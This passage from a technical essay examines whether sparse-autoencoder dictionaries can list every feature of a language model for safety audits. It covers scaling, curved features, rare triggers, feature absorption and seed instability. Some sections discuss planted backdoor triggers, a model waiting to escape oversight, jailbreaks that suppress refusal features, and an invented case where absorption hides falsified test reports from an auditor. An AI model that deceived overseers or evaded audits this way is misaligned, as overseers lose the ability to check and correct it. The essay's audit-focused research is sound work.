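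Larger language models also seem to need larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues held the number of active entries constant and found that larger models needed more entries to reach the same error, and that adding entries reduced the error less. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 433 interpretable features in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 14,022 in a Llama model with 8 billion, about 32 times as many features for 16 times the parameters. But the models come from different families, and the SAE for the larger one could use more entries per token, so model size may not explain all of the difference.

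The researchers who built the largest dictionaries of 2024 did not think they were close to a full list. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" (quoted in Adler and Shavit). OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* estimated that a full map of a frontier model might take "billions or trillions of features".

### Curved features

These estimates assume that new entries describe new features, which may not hold if some features are curved. For example, language models represent the days of the week roughly as points around a circle, and describing a circle takes more than one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When they moved the activation gradually from "Wednesday"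 to "Thursday", the model's output changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

An SAE could represent a circle with a handful of entries or with dozens, each covering a short arc. In toy experiments in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), adding entries around a circle kept reducing the loss slightly. An SAE might therefore use new entries to divide common curved features more finely and never represent rare features.

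Whether this happens depends on two rates. In their model, the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), so a large α means that frequencies fall quickly. The loss on a curved feature with n entries is proportional to n^−β, so a small β means that extra entries keep helping for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of entries N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

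N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, and a dictionary 1,000 times larger finds only about 126 times as many features. One curved feature can be enough to reduce the number found. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs behave this way. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. One highly speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34. Those values would put SAEs in the bad case. But the points on a hollow sphere are all the same distance from the centre, which is like assuming that a feature always has the same strength. When the strength varied, which is more realistic, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra entries after about two per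 dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this result probably the strongest argument against the worry.

They also looked for signs of the problem in Google DeepMind's original Gemma Scope dictionaries. Entries that divide one curve finely should have nearly parallel directions, but very few entries in these dictionaries did. In an image model, a larger share of entries had close neighbours, although some may have been duplicates. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs break up curved features, covering some stretches with redundant entries and splitting others more finely than necessary. So curves increase the number of entries, but there is little sign so far that they take up most of a dictionary.

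### The largest dictionaries in 2026

The largest published size for an SAE still appears to be 34 million entries, from 2024. According to Blockchain News' *Largest Sparse Autoencoders Trained on Thousands of Chips*, Olah wrote in February 2026 that his team had trained the largest SAEs to date across thousands of chips. The report doesn't give their size, so Anthropic may have passed 34 million entries by a wide margin.

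Public dictionaries are much smaller. Most of those in *Qwen-Scope* have 16 times as many entries as the activation has numbers, and the largest ratio is 64. A billion entries for a 4,096-number activation would be a ratio of about 244,000. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Qwen, a dictionary with 65,536 entries will usually miss concepts that appear less than once in about 65,000 tokens. By the same rule, the million-entry dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 would capture concepts up to about 15 times rarer.

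### Combinations and families

A dictionary with no entry for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other entries. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by combining an entry for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. A thousand entries form almost 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so a moderately sized dictionary could describe a huge number of rare concepts.

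This helps more with reconstructing activations than with inspecting them. If a dangerous concept exists only as a combination of harmless entries, reading the entries one by one will not reveal it. An inspector would have to know which combinations to look for, or trace how the model uses them.

Olah proposed a more promising way to deal with so many features, based on his observation that they often form families whose members differ in one or two variables. In vision models, the same detector recurs at different angles, sizes and colours, and the weights connecting the detectors vary in the same regular way. Some language models have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. If a family like this covered 10,000 tokens in 50 languages, it would have 500,000 members, but one rule with two variables would describe them all. Olah compared this to a large database, which people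 can understand through its structure without reading every record.

Templeton and colleagues found some organisation of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet. Entries with similar directions tended to have related meanings. For example, the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge entry included entries for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Part of the increase in entries in larger dictionaries comes from feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco entry, while the largest had eleven narrower ones, which an inspector might read as a group. Other entries had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary, such as a cluster about earthquakes that appeared in the two larger ones.

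Bhalla and colleagues have started to automate the grouping. Their method looks for entries that tend to fire together or tend to exclude one another, as entries for different parts of one curve do. It recovered known curves and found new ones. They call it unreliable because many entries respond to a mixture of things, but they consider it the best option until there are better tools than SAEs.

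Most of Olah's examples came from vision models, and he expected superposition to hide similar structure in language models. Families would also save more work in interpreting features than in training dictionaries, since researchers normally have to find the members before they can see what connects them. A regular family might let them predict missing members, such as the London boroughs without entries. But they would learn the rule from members already in the dictionary, and could infer little from it about a missing member that breaks it. A feature that makes a model behave badly in one rare situation could be such an exception.

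## Could a feature stay out of the catalogue however large it grows?

Some features might be missing from the dictionary however large it grows. The SAE's training data may never activate them, the model may not store them as single directions, or they may lie outside the layer that the dictionary covers. Some of what a model does might not involve features at all.

### Features that the training data never activates

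An SAE learns only from the activations in its training data. Suppose a model behaves dangerously after a trigger that occurs once in a trillion tokens. In ten billion tokens of training data, the expected number of occurrences is

10¹⁰ ÷ 10¹² = 0.01

so there is about a 99% chance that the data contain none. Adding entries doesn't change this, because the new entries would learn from the same data. If an SAE needs 1,000 examples of a concept, as in the earlier cost estimate, researchers would have to collect a quadrillion tokens. In Anthropic's research updates for July 2024, Olah compared very rare features to dark matter. Without significant breakthroughs, he wrote, it may be "effectively impossible" to find features rarer than some level.

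A feature can also be common when people use a model but rare in the text that researchers train the SAE on. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, studied this using refusal as an example. Arditi and others had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs for the same layer of a small Qwen chat model, one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 dictionary entries and was trained on 400 million tokens.

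It took more than 32 entries from the web-text dictionary to match the refusal direction better than one entry from the chat dictionary. The chat entry fired mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The closest entry in the web-text dictionary fired on words such as "bomb" and seemed to represent harm in general. This difference was hard to predict from the usual scores, since the web-text dictionary explained 75% of the variance on chat data and the chat dictionary explained 81%.

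This result helps show whether a concept needs to be frequent in the SAE's training text or in the model's, which Templeton and colleagues could not determine. The SAEs were trained on different text but the same model, so the SAE's text clearly matters. Kissane and colleagues suspected that harmful instructions were too rare in web text to get one of the dictionary's 32,768 entries. If so, a larger dictionary might have found the feature, but they left that test for later. They also trained only one dictionary per dataset, on one small model.

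Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, give a reason to doubt that such features are wholly absent. They used general text to train dictionaries on six base models, which had not yet had any chat training. When they applied these dictionaries to the chat versions of the models, reconstruction was only 7–8% worse. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they combined the 64 entries that best distinguished harmful from harmless instructions. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Yet removing the combination from the activations disabled refusal about as well as removing the refusal direction itself.

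Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones. That is encouraging for enumerative safety, because a dictionary trained on ordinary text would already contain most of the features a new behaviour uses. But refusal was spread over many entries, and the researchers found the right 64 because they already knew which behaviour to look for.

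Refusal may not be a single feature. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although steering along any of them has a similar effect. A dictionary could therefore match the average refusal direction well and still lack an entry for a particular kind of refusal. Entries can also fail to fire when the subject changes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested Gemma 2 dictionary entries that indicate whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently between domains.

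### Features with more than one dimension

The simplest catalogue would list one direction per feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for features that need more than one. It calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A location might be reducible, because a model could store latitude and longitude as two separate features.

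The weekday circle mentioned earlier is their main example of a feature that passes. If the seven days are spaced 360° ÷ 7 ≈ 51° apart, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so a reader needs both coordinates. The circle also makes arithmetic easier, since going forward two days is always a turn of about 103°.

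Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day, so the models were using the circle. GPT-2 has a similar circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a model can represent something without being able to use it for a given task.

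The dictionaries did contain the circles. Engels and colleagues found them by grouping SAE entries with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed together. Anyone reading those entries separately would have seen only fragments, and Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting fragments in isolation can suggest a meaning that isn't there. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method was too weak.

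Later work suggests that the weekday circle may be easier to list than it first appeared. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" shifted a day's activation towards the previous day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the clock times did. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted.

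When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Activations from ordinary text also clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty. Seven entries might therefore be enough to list the days, but to understand the arithmetic, an inspector would also need to know how the days are arranged. The output changed more smoothly when the researchers steered at a late layer, so how continuous a feature looks can depend on where they intervene.

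### Features that depend on magnitude

Olah argued in Anthropic's July 2024 updates that features with several dimensions would require little change to existing methods. He cared more about two other properties: that a model combines features by adding them, and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. He wrote that if these failed, it would be "back to the drawing board".

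Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small recurrent networks whose features cannot be described by direction alone. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. These networks had to repeat up to nine random tokens, and the smallest ones stored each token at a scale that depended on its position in the sequence.

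A simplified version needs only one number. Let token A be 1 and token B be −1, and store two tokens by adding the first at full size to the second at one tenth:

| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 |
| B, A | −0.9 |
| B, B | −1.1 |

The sign of the stored number gives the first token. Subtracting that token's value leaves 0.1 or −0.1, which gives the second. But a standard SAE entry fires when the number is above some threshold, or when it is below some threshold. However large the dictionary is, no such entry can fire on exactly the sequences that end in A, which are stored as 1.1 and −0.9.

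In networks with 48 and 64 units, Csordás and colleagues could almost never change a stored token by editing linear directions, but editing by magnitude worked 83% and 87% of the time. In networks with 512 and 1,024 units, linear edits worked 91% and 100% of the time. The small networks may have used magnitude because they lacked room for separate directions. This result shows that a network can store tokens by magnitude, but it is only weak evidence about the language models that auditors would inspect, which have far wider layers and a different design.

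Even a feature stored as a direction may be hard to read with a linear method, as the earlier example of two opposite features showed. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng also treat linear storage and linear reading as separate claims in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. An SAE has a nearly linear encoder, so it could miss some of these features.

A list of the features that are present may also leave out how they relate. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that most computer programs use data structures far more complex than an unordered collection. "The model deceived the user" and "the user deceived the model" involve the same three concepts. Unless the features also represent who did what to whom, both sentences would produce the same list.

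### Features outside the chosen layer

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries cover only the middle of the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly to reduce the problem of cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each produce part of a feature. At the middle of the model, the running total includes only what earlier layers have added, so a feature that first appears near the end cannot be in these dictionaries.

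Researchers could train a separate dictionary for every layer, but a feature that persists through 20 layers might then appear 20 times. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from the activations of several layers or models at once. Galichin and colleagues cite work in which a crosscoder trained on both a base model and its fine-tuned version revealed concepts specific to the fine-tuned model, such as using tools and apologising. A crosscoder still learns from activations, so it has the same difficulty with triggers that are absent from the data.

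Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. A transcoder approximates the MLP's computation instead of rebuilding an activation. It uses a few active entries to predict the MLP's output from its input. Researchers can then use the entries' weights alone to calculate how one entry affects another. If the first entry's output direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the second's input weights are (−1, 0), the connection is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6, so the first tends to reduce the second's activation. The connection has the same strength on every input, which is useful for a check that must cover inputs nobody has tried.

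A transcoder of this kind doesn't cover attention, whose behaviour depends on pairs of tokens. Anthropic's July 2024 updates describe very small models with a single attention-only layer. For each attention unit, one table shows how strongly each token in the vocabulary attends to every other, and a second shows how that changes the prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion cells. Together the tables contain rules such as "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C". The model stores such a rule in its weights, but the rule doesn't affect its activations until A and B occur together. An inspector could find the rule in the tables of a one-layer model, but larger models have many layers of attention that build on one another.

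### Computations that may not use features

All the methods so far look for features in some form. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, questions whether features could ever describe a whole model. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but argues that enumerative safety depends on the much stronger "strong feature hypothesis". This is the claim that everything a network computes passes through such directions, and that people can understand each one in isolation.

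One of Smith's examples is AlphaZero, which plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it searches 200 moves deep and prefers move A to move B. The program must record that it chose A, but the reasons are spread over the whole search, and there may be no variable that represents them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Some tacit knowledge seems unavoidable. If a network looked up an explicit rule for how knights move, another part would have to apply that rule. Applying a rule can't always require looking up another one, so at some point the network must behave correctly without an explicit rule.

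Smith extends the argument to goals. Many animals behave as if they were trying to spread their genes, although they have no representation of that aim, only many separate habits that serve it. A language model might pursue a goal in the same way, in which case a complete list of its features would not include the goal. Other features might exist but mean little by themselves, just as the counter in a program's loop makes sense only to someone who understands the loop.

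One reader of the essay argued that directions are likely wherever a network combines pieces of information and makes a decision in the same layer, because a boundary between two choices has a direction perpendicular to it. This is a good reason to expect a direction for the choice to refuse or comply, but Smith's worry concerns the reasons for that choice. Another reader doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a model without features from one whose features people cannot understand. Smith answered that a mechanism that had a clear function but did not reduce to individual directions would count against the hypothesis, and cited the weekday circles as a partial example.

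The chess example is also less worrying for language models than for AlphaZero, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. The comparison with animals is limited too, because habits that serve a goal in familiar surroundings often fail in new ones, as when a moth circles a lamp. A model that successfully deceived its overseers in unfamiliar situations would probably need to represent what they know and what they might check. Tacit goals are therefore more plausible for routine behaviour.

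In a later review of the essay, Smith regretted not being more confident and suggested that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith still considers SAEs useful for exploring models. In the essay, Smith writes that searching for explicit features may work well for finding examples of danger, but objects to using such a search as a guarantee.

### Safety features that stay silent

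On any one prompt, about 99% of a dictionary's entries are inactive. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, distinguish two reasons. The prompt may have nothing to do with the feature, or it may contain something that would activate the feature if other active features didn't suppress it. Suppose a prompt raises a feature's score by 3 and other features lower it by 4. The total is −1, which a ReLU turns into 0. A prompt unrelated to the feature might also give 0, so a record of activity would be the same for both.

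In five open models with one to eight billion parameters, Swain and Dutta found evidence that jailbreaks can work partly by suppressing features that refusal depends on. Methods that follow only active features miss this suppression. Swain and Dutta note that Ameisen and others had acknowledged the problem in their work on circuit tracing.

The dictionaries contain the features in this study because those features fire on other prompts. An inspector could read their labels but would not see that they mattered in a conversation where they did not fire. A dangerous feature would be a harder case if other features suppressed it on every token of the training data, because the SAE would have no examples of it to learn from. Swain and Dutta's search begins with features that fire on some prompts, so it could not have found such a feature.

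### Would a dangerous disposition be hard to find?

A dictionary may be especially likely to miss a dangerous disposition. If a model misbehaves on ordinary inputs, its developers will probably notice and train the behaviour away, so any misbehaviour that remains is more likely to depend on unusual conditions. In the simplest case, the condition is a secret phrase that someone planted in the training data. The model might need only a narrow rule in its weights to detect the phrase, and it could then misbehave using ordinary skills such as writing code. Fine-tuning could also spread a disposition over many existing features, as the 64 entries for refusal suggest.

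A model that waits for an opportunity to escape oversight is different, because it has to check whether the opportunity has come. If it checks once every thousand tokens, it does so ten million times in ten billion tokens, even if it never acts. An SAE would then have plenty of examples, provided its training text resembles the situations in which the model checks. Web text might not resemble them, but records of the model at work probably would. With suitable data, a disposition may also appear in fewer entries, as refusal did in the chat dictionary, where it had a single entry.

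The concepts involved in such a plan are probably common too. Besides features for deception, Templeton and colleagues found some for treacherous turns, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. Galichin and colleagues cite research in which training on harmful material amplified "misaligned persona" features that the base model already had. A large dictionary would therefore be more likely to miss a planted trigger than the concepts involved in long-term deception. But harmless models have those concepts too, so the trigger may be all that distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one.

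## Is there one correct set of features to list?

Even with a large enough dictionary and broad enough training data, an auditor would still need the third premise of enumerative safety, that there is one correct list of features. Researchers have tested this premise by training several dictionaries for the same model and comparing their entries. If there is one correct list and sparse autoencoders find it, a larger dictionary should keep all the entries of a smaller one and add new ones, and two dictionaries of the same size should have the same entries.

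### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a broad entry with several narrower ones that have similar directions and related meanings. For example, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco entry in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found an entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

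Some splits are harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found one entry for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L" in a dictionary for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. An inspector can easily find both and treat them as one. Similarly, if the eleven San Francisco entries together fire wherever the original did, the split has only added detail.

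Other splits change what the list contains. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of an entry for punctuation marks that splits, in a larger dictionary, into entries for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model uses "punctuation mark" as a single feature, the larger dictionary no longer lists that feature, and its direction remains only as a component of each narrower entry.

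A larger dictionary can also merge properties, as in the earlier example of an entry for French legal text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. If the dictionary has six entries, one for each colour and each shape, a blue square activates two of them. If it has nine, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one, but the dictionary has no entry for blue.

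### Feature absorption

In the worst kind of split, the general entry stays in the dictionary but stops firing on some of the cases it appears to cover. Chanin and colleagues named this "feature absorption". They studied it using the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every token. For each letter, they trained a probe on Gemma's activations, then looked for the entry that best matched the probe in Google DeepMind's public dictionaries, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 entries. None of the dictionaries classified first letters as accurately as the probes did.

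One entry seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most such tokens but not on "short", although the model could identify that word's first letter. An entry for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the first entry's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" entry hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other. Removing it made little difference once Chanin and colleagues had taken the S component out of its direction.

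The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. In one of their toy experiments, a general feature is present on 25% of inputs and a specific feature on 5%, always together with the general one. Each has strength 1. If each has its own entry, the average total activity is

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

If the specific entry's direction includes the general feature, the general entry can stay silent whenever the specific one fires:

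0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, so training selects the second, which has the lower penalty. The combined direction is longer, with length √2, but if the penalty accounts for this, the total is 0.27, still lower than 0.30. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on this data learned the absorbed version. When all the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one correctly.

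Absorption was weaker when the features behaved less regularly. When the general feature varied in strength, its entry still fired at 0.22 if both features were at full strength, but did not fire if the general feature dropped to 0.75. When the specific feature sometimes occurred without the general one, the general feature's entry fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both.

Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate varied widely between letters, and it was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries per token. These rates are probably underestimates, because the researchers counted a case only if the probe was right, the main entries for the letter were not active at all, and one other entry was clearly responsible for the model's answer. They also couldn't measure absorption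 beyond layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to another token.

### A deception entry with a gap

An invented example shows how absorption could mislead an auditor. Suppose a model represents deception by the direction (1, 0) and falsified test results by (0, 1). Out of a million tokens, 1,000 involve deception, and 100 of those involve falsified test results. The dictionary has a "deception" entry with the direction (1, 0) and a "test results" entry with the direction (1, 1).

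| Kind of token | Number | Activation | "Deception" entry | "Test results" entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, spy novels and other deception | 900 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Falsified test results | 100 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect, and the total activity is 1,000 instead of 1,100. An auditor who looks up "deception" sees an entry that fires on scams and novels but never on the model's reports about its own work. The evidence of dishonest reports is in the other entry, whose label might mention only software testing, so the auditor would naturally conclude that the model reports its work honestly. Suppressing the deception entry would also leave the model's behaviour on those 100 tokens unchanged.

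If falsified test results had been too rare to get their own entry, the general entry would have fired on them. Enlarging the dictionary can therefore make a general entry stop firing on cases it used to cover.

### Stitching dictionaries and breaking up entries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by stitching, or moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding an entry improves the reconstruction, the entry is novel and carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the combined dictionary includes it twice. Such an entry is a re-description and works only as a replacement for the old entries it resembles.

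The researchers used eight dictionaries for the small model GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted entries by similarity. For GPT-2, an entry counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. Bussmann and colleagues say that when a dictionary doubles in size, about a third of the entries are generally novel.

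One novel entry fired on the phrase "make sure". The closest entries in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where it fired, reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 for the smaller dictionary, but only from 2.23 to 2.52 for the larger one. This suggests the smaller dictionary was missing something the larger one captured, rather than describing it more coarsely.

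Leask and colleagues could turn a dictionary of 768 entries into one of 12,288 step by step, by adding the novel entries and then swapping in the re-descriptions. Both kinds of change improved the reconstruction on average. Some re-descriptions resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To see whether such entries break down further, the researchers trained a meta-dictionary, an SAE whose training data are the directions of another dictionary's entries. The meta-dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. An AI model that read only the descriptions of the parts picked the original entry from five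 options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The parts also resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, so the larger dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of the smaller one's entries. But the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of the difference between entries unexplained. Absorption could also produce some of these combinations. Einstein is always a scientist, so an SAE can activate fewer entries by building "scientist" into the Einstein entry, even if the model stores the two separately.

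Leask and colleagues concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and that researchers should pick the size that suits their task. They were unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were smaller than the largest ones for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### The same data with different random seeds

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the directions, and counted an entry as shared if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine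 similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries each for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their entries. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. As dictionaries were added, the unmatched share best fitted a curve that levels off above zero, which suggests that more runs would keep producing entries that no other run finds.

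Many unmatched entries were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. So an unmatched entry isn't necessarily noise, and a single run can miss properties that another run finds.

How much dictionaries agree across seeds depends on how they are trained. Earlier work on GPT-2, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that dictionaries were stable across seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, they shared more than 90% of their entries. Those dictionaries were smaller and used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable than TopK. Longer training increased the overlap,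 but adding entries reduced it, which is a problem for enumerative safety because it needs very large dictionaries.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on GPT-2 to see which entries reappear across runs. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most entries reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable entries fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing unstable entries harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries to compensate for how rarely they fire.

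Unstable entries can still describe something real. Suppose activations are spread evenly over a plane. One SAE learns three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both rebuild every point equally well, but each entry is 60° from its nearest counterparts, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of the entries match. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this kind of ambiguity. The unstable entries of different runs pointed in different directions but spanned much the same region of activation space. By their measure, that region takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable entries, so it is too large for an inspector to tell from the region alone which properties lie in it.

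The small average effect of unstable entries is reassuring for research on how models usually work, but less so for an audit, because rare features hardly affect an average.

### Dictionaries designed to be more consistent

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. It trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the entries of the smaller ones. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own entries, and the training loss adds up the errors from all of them.

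In the deception example, suppose the small inner dictionary contains the "deception" entry but not the "test results" entry. If the deception entry doesn't fire on falsified test results, the inner dictionary returns (0, 0) for the activation (1, 1), with a squared error of 2. If it fires, the inner dictionary returns (1, 0), with an error of 1. Over the 100 tokens, absorption adds 100 to the error. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it reduces the penalty by only 10, so training keeps the general entry active. If both entries belonged to the innermost dictionary, absorption would lower the total loss, as it does in an ordinary SAE.

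Ordinary SAEs showed the problem in tests on a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 entries had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 entries, the corresponding entry no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own entry. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active entries per token, Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption than standard ones but slightly worse reconstruction.

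*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites similar results from a standard benchmark, but notes that the design doesn't guarantee the same entries in every training run. According to *HiPACE* (2026), the theoretical argument that the smallest level learns the general feature needs an extra assumption, because the average activation also contains contributions from the specific features.

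Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and others developed for large vision models, are meant to reduce the differences between runs. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the method makes dictionaries more stable by anchoring their entries to archetypes, which are reference points derived from the data. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from the entries that reappeared most reliably. After brief further training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

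Agreement between runs does not prove that a list is correct. If researchers fixed all the directions in advance, every run would produce the same dictionary, whether or not the model used those directions. Choosing the most reproducible entries also tends to discard the rare ones, which an auditor may most need to see.

### When theory predicts a single answer

SAEs trained from different random seeds could find different features because no correct list exists, or because each SAE finds a different part of the correct list. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the second explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with M features in total and at most K present at once, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They also require every dictionary to have directions distinct enough for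 its entries' activities to be recoverable. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of the same size can describe the activations exactly with K entries at a time. No dictionary of any size can describe them exactly with fewer than K, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some activations. For M = 100,000 and K = 50, a dictionary of 99,999 entries would sometimes need 100 or more at once.

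The theorem doesn't rule out a dictionary with more than M entries that also uses K at a time, and it doesn't establish whether real models meet its assumptions. To make the theory testable, Peng and colleagues proved that dictionaries too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones if researchers allow the right number of active entries. The guarantee is weak. If the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers only about √m features in a dictionary of m entries, up to a constant, which is on the order of a thousand features for a million entries. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

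They tested the predictions on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. The figure for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, was usually about 1% and never more than 15%.

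The theory also predicts that a general entry lost through splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. The entry for words starting with "a" behaved this way in one of the models. For each beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the entry fired.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

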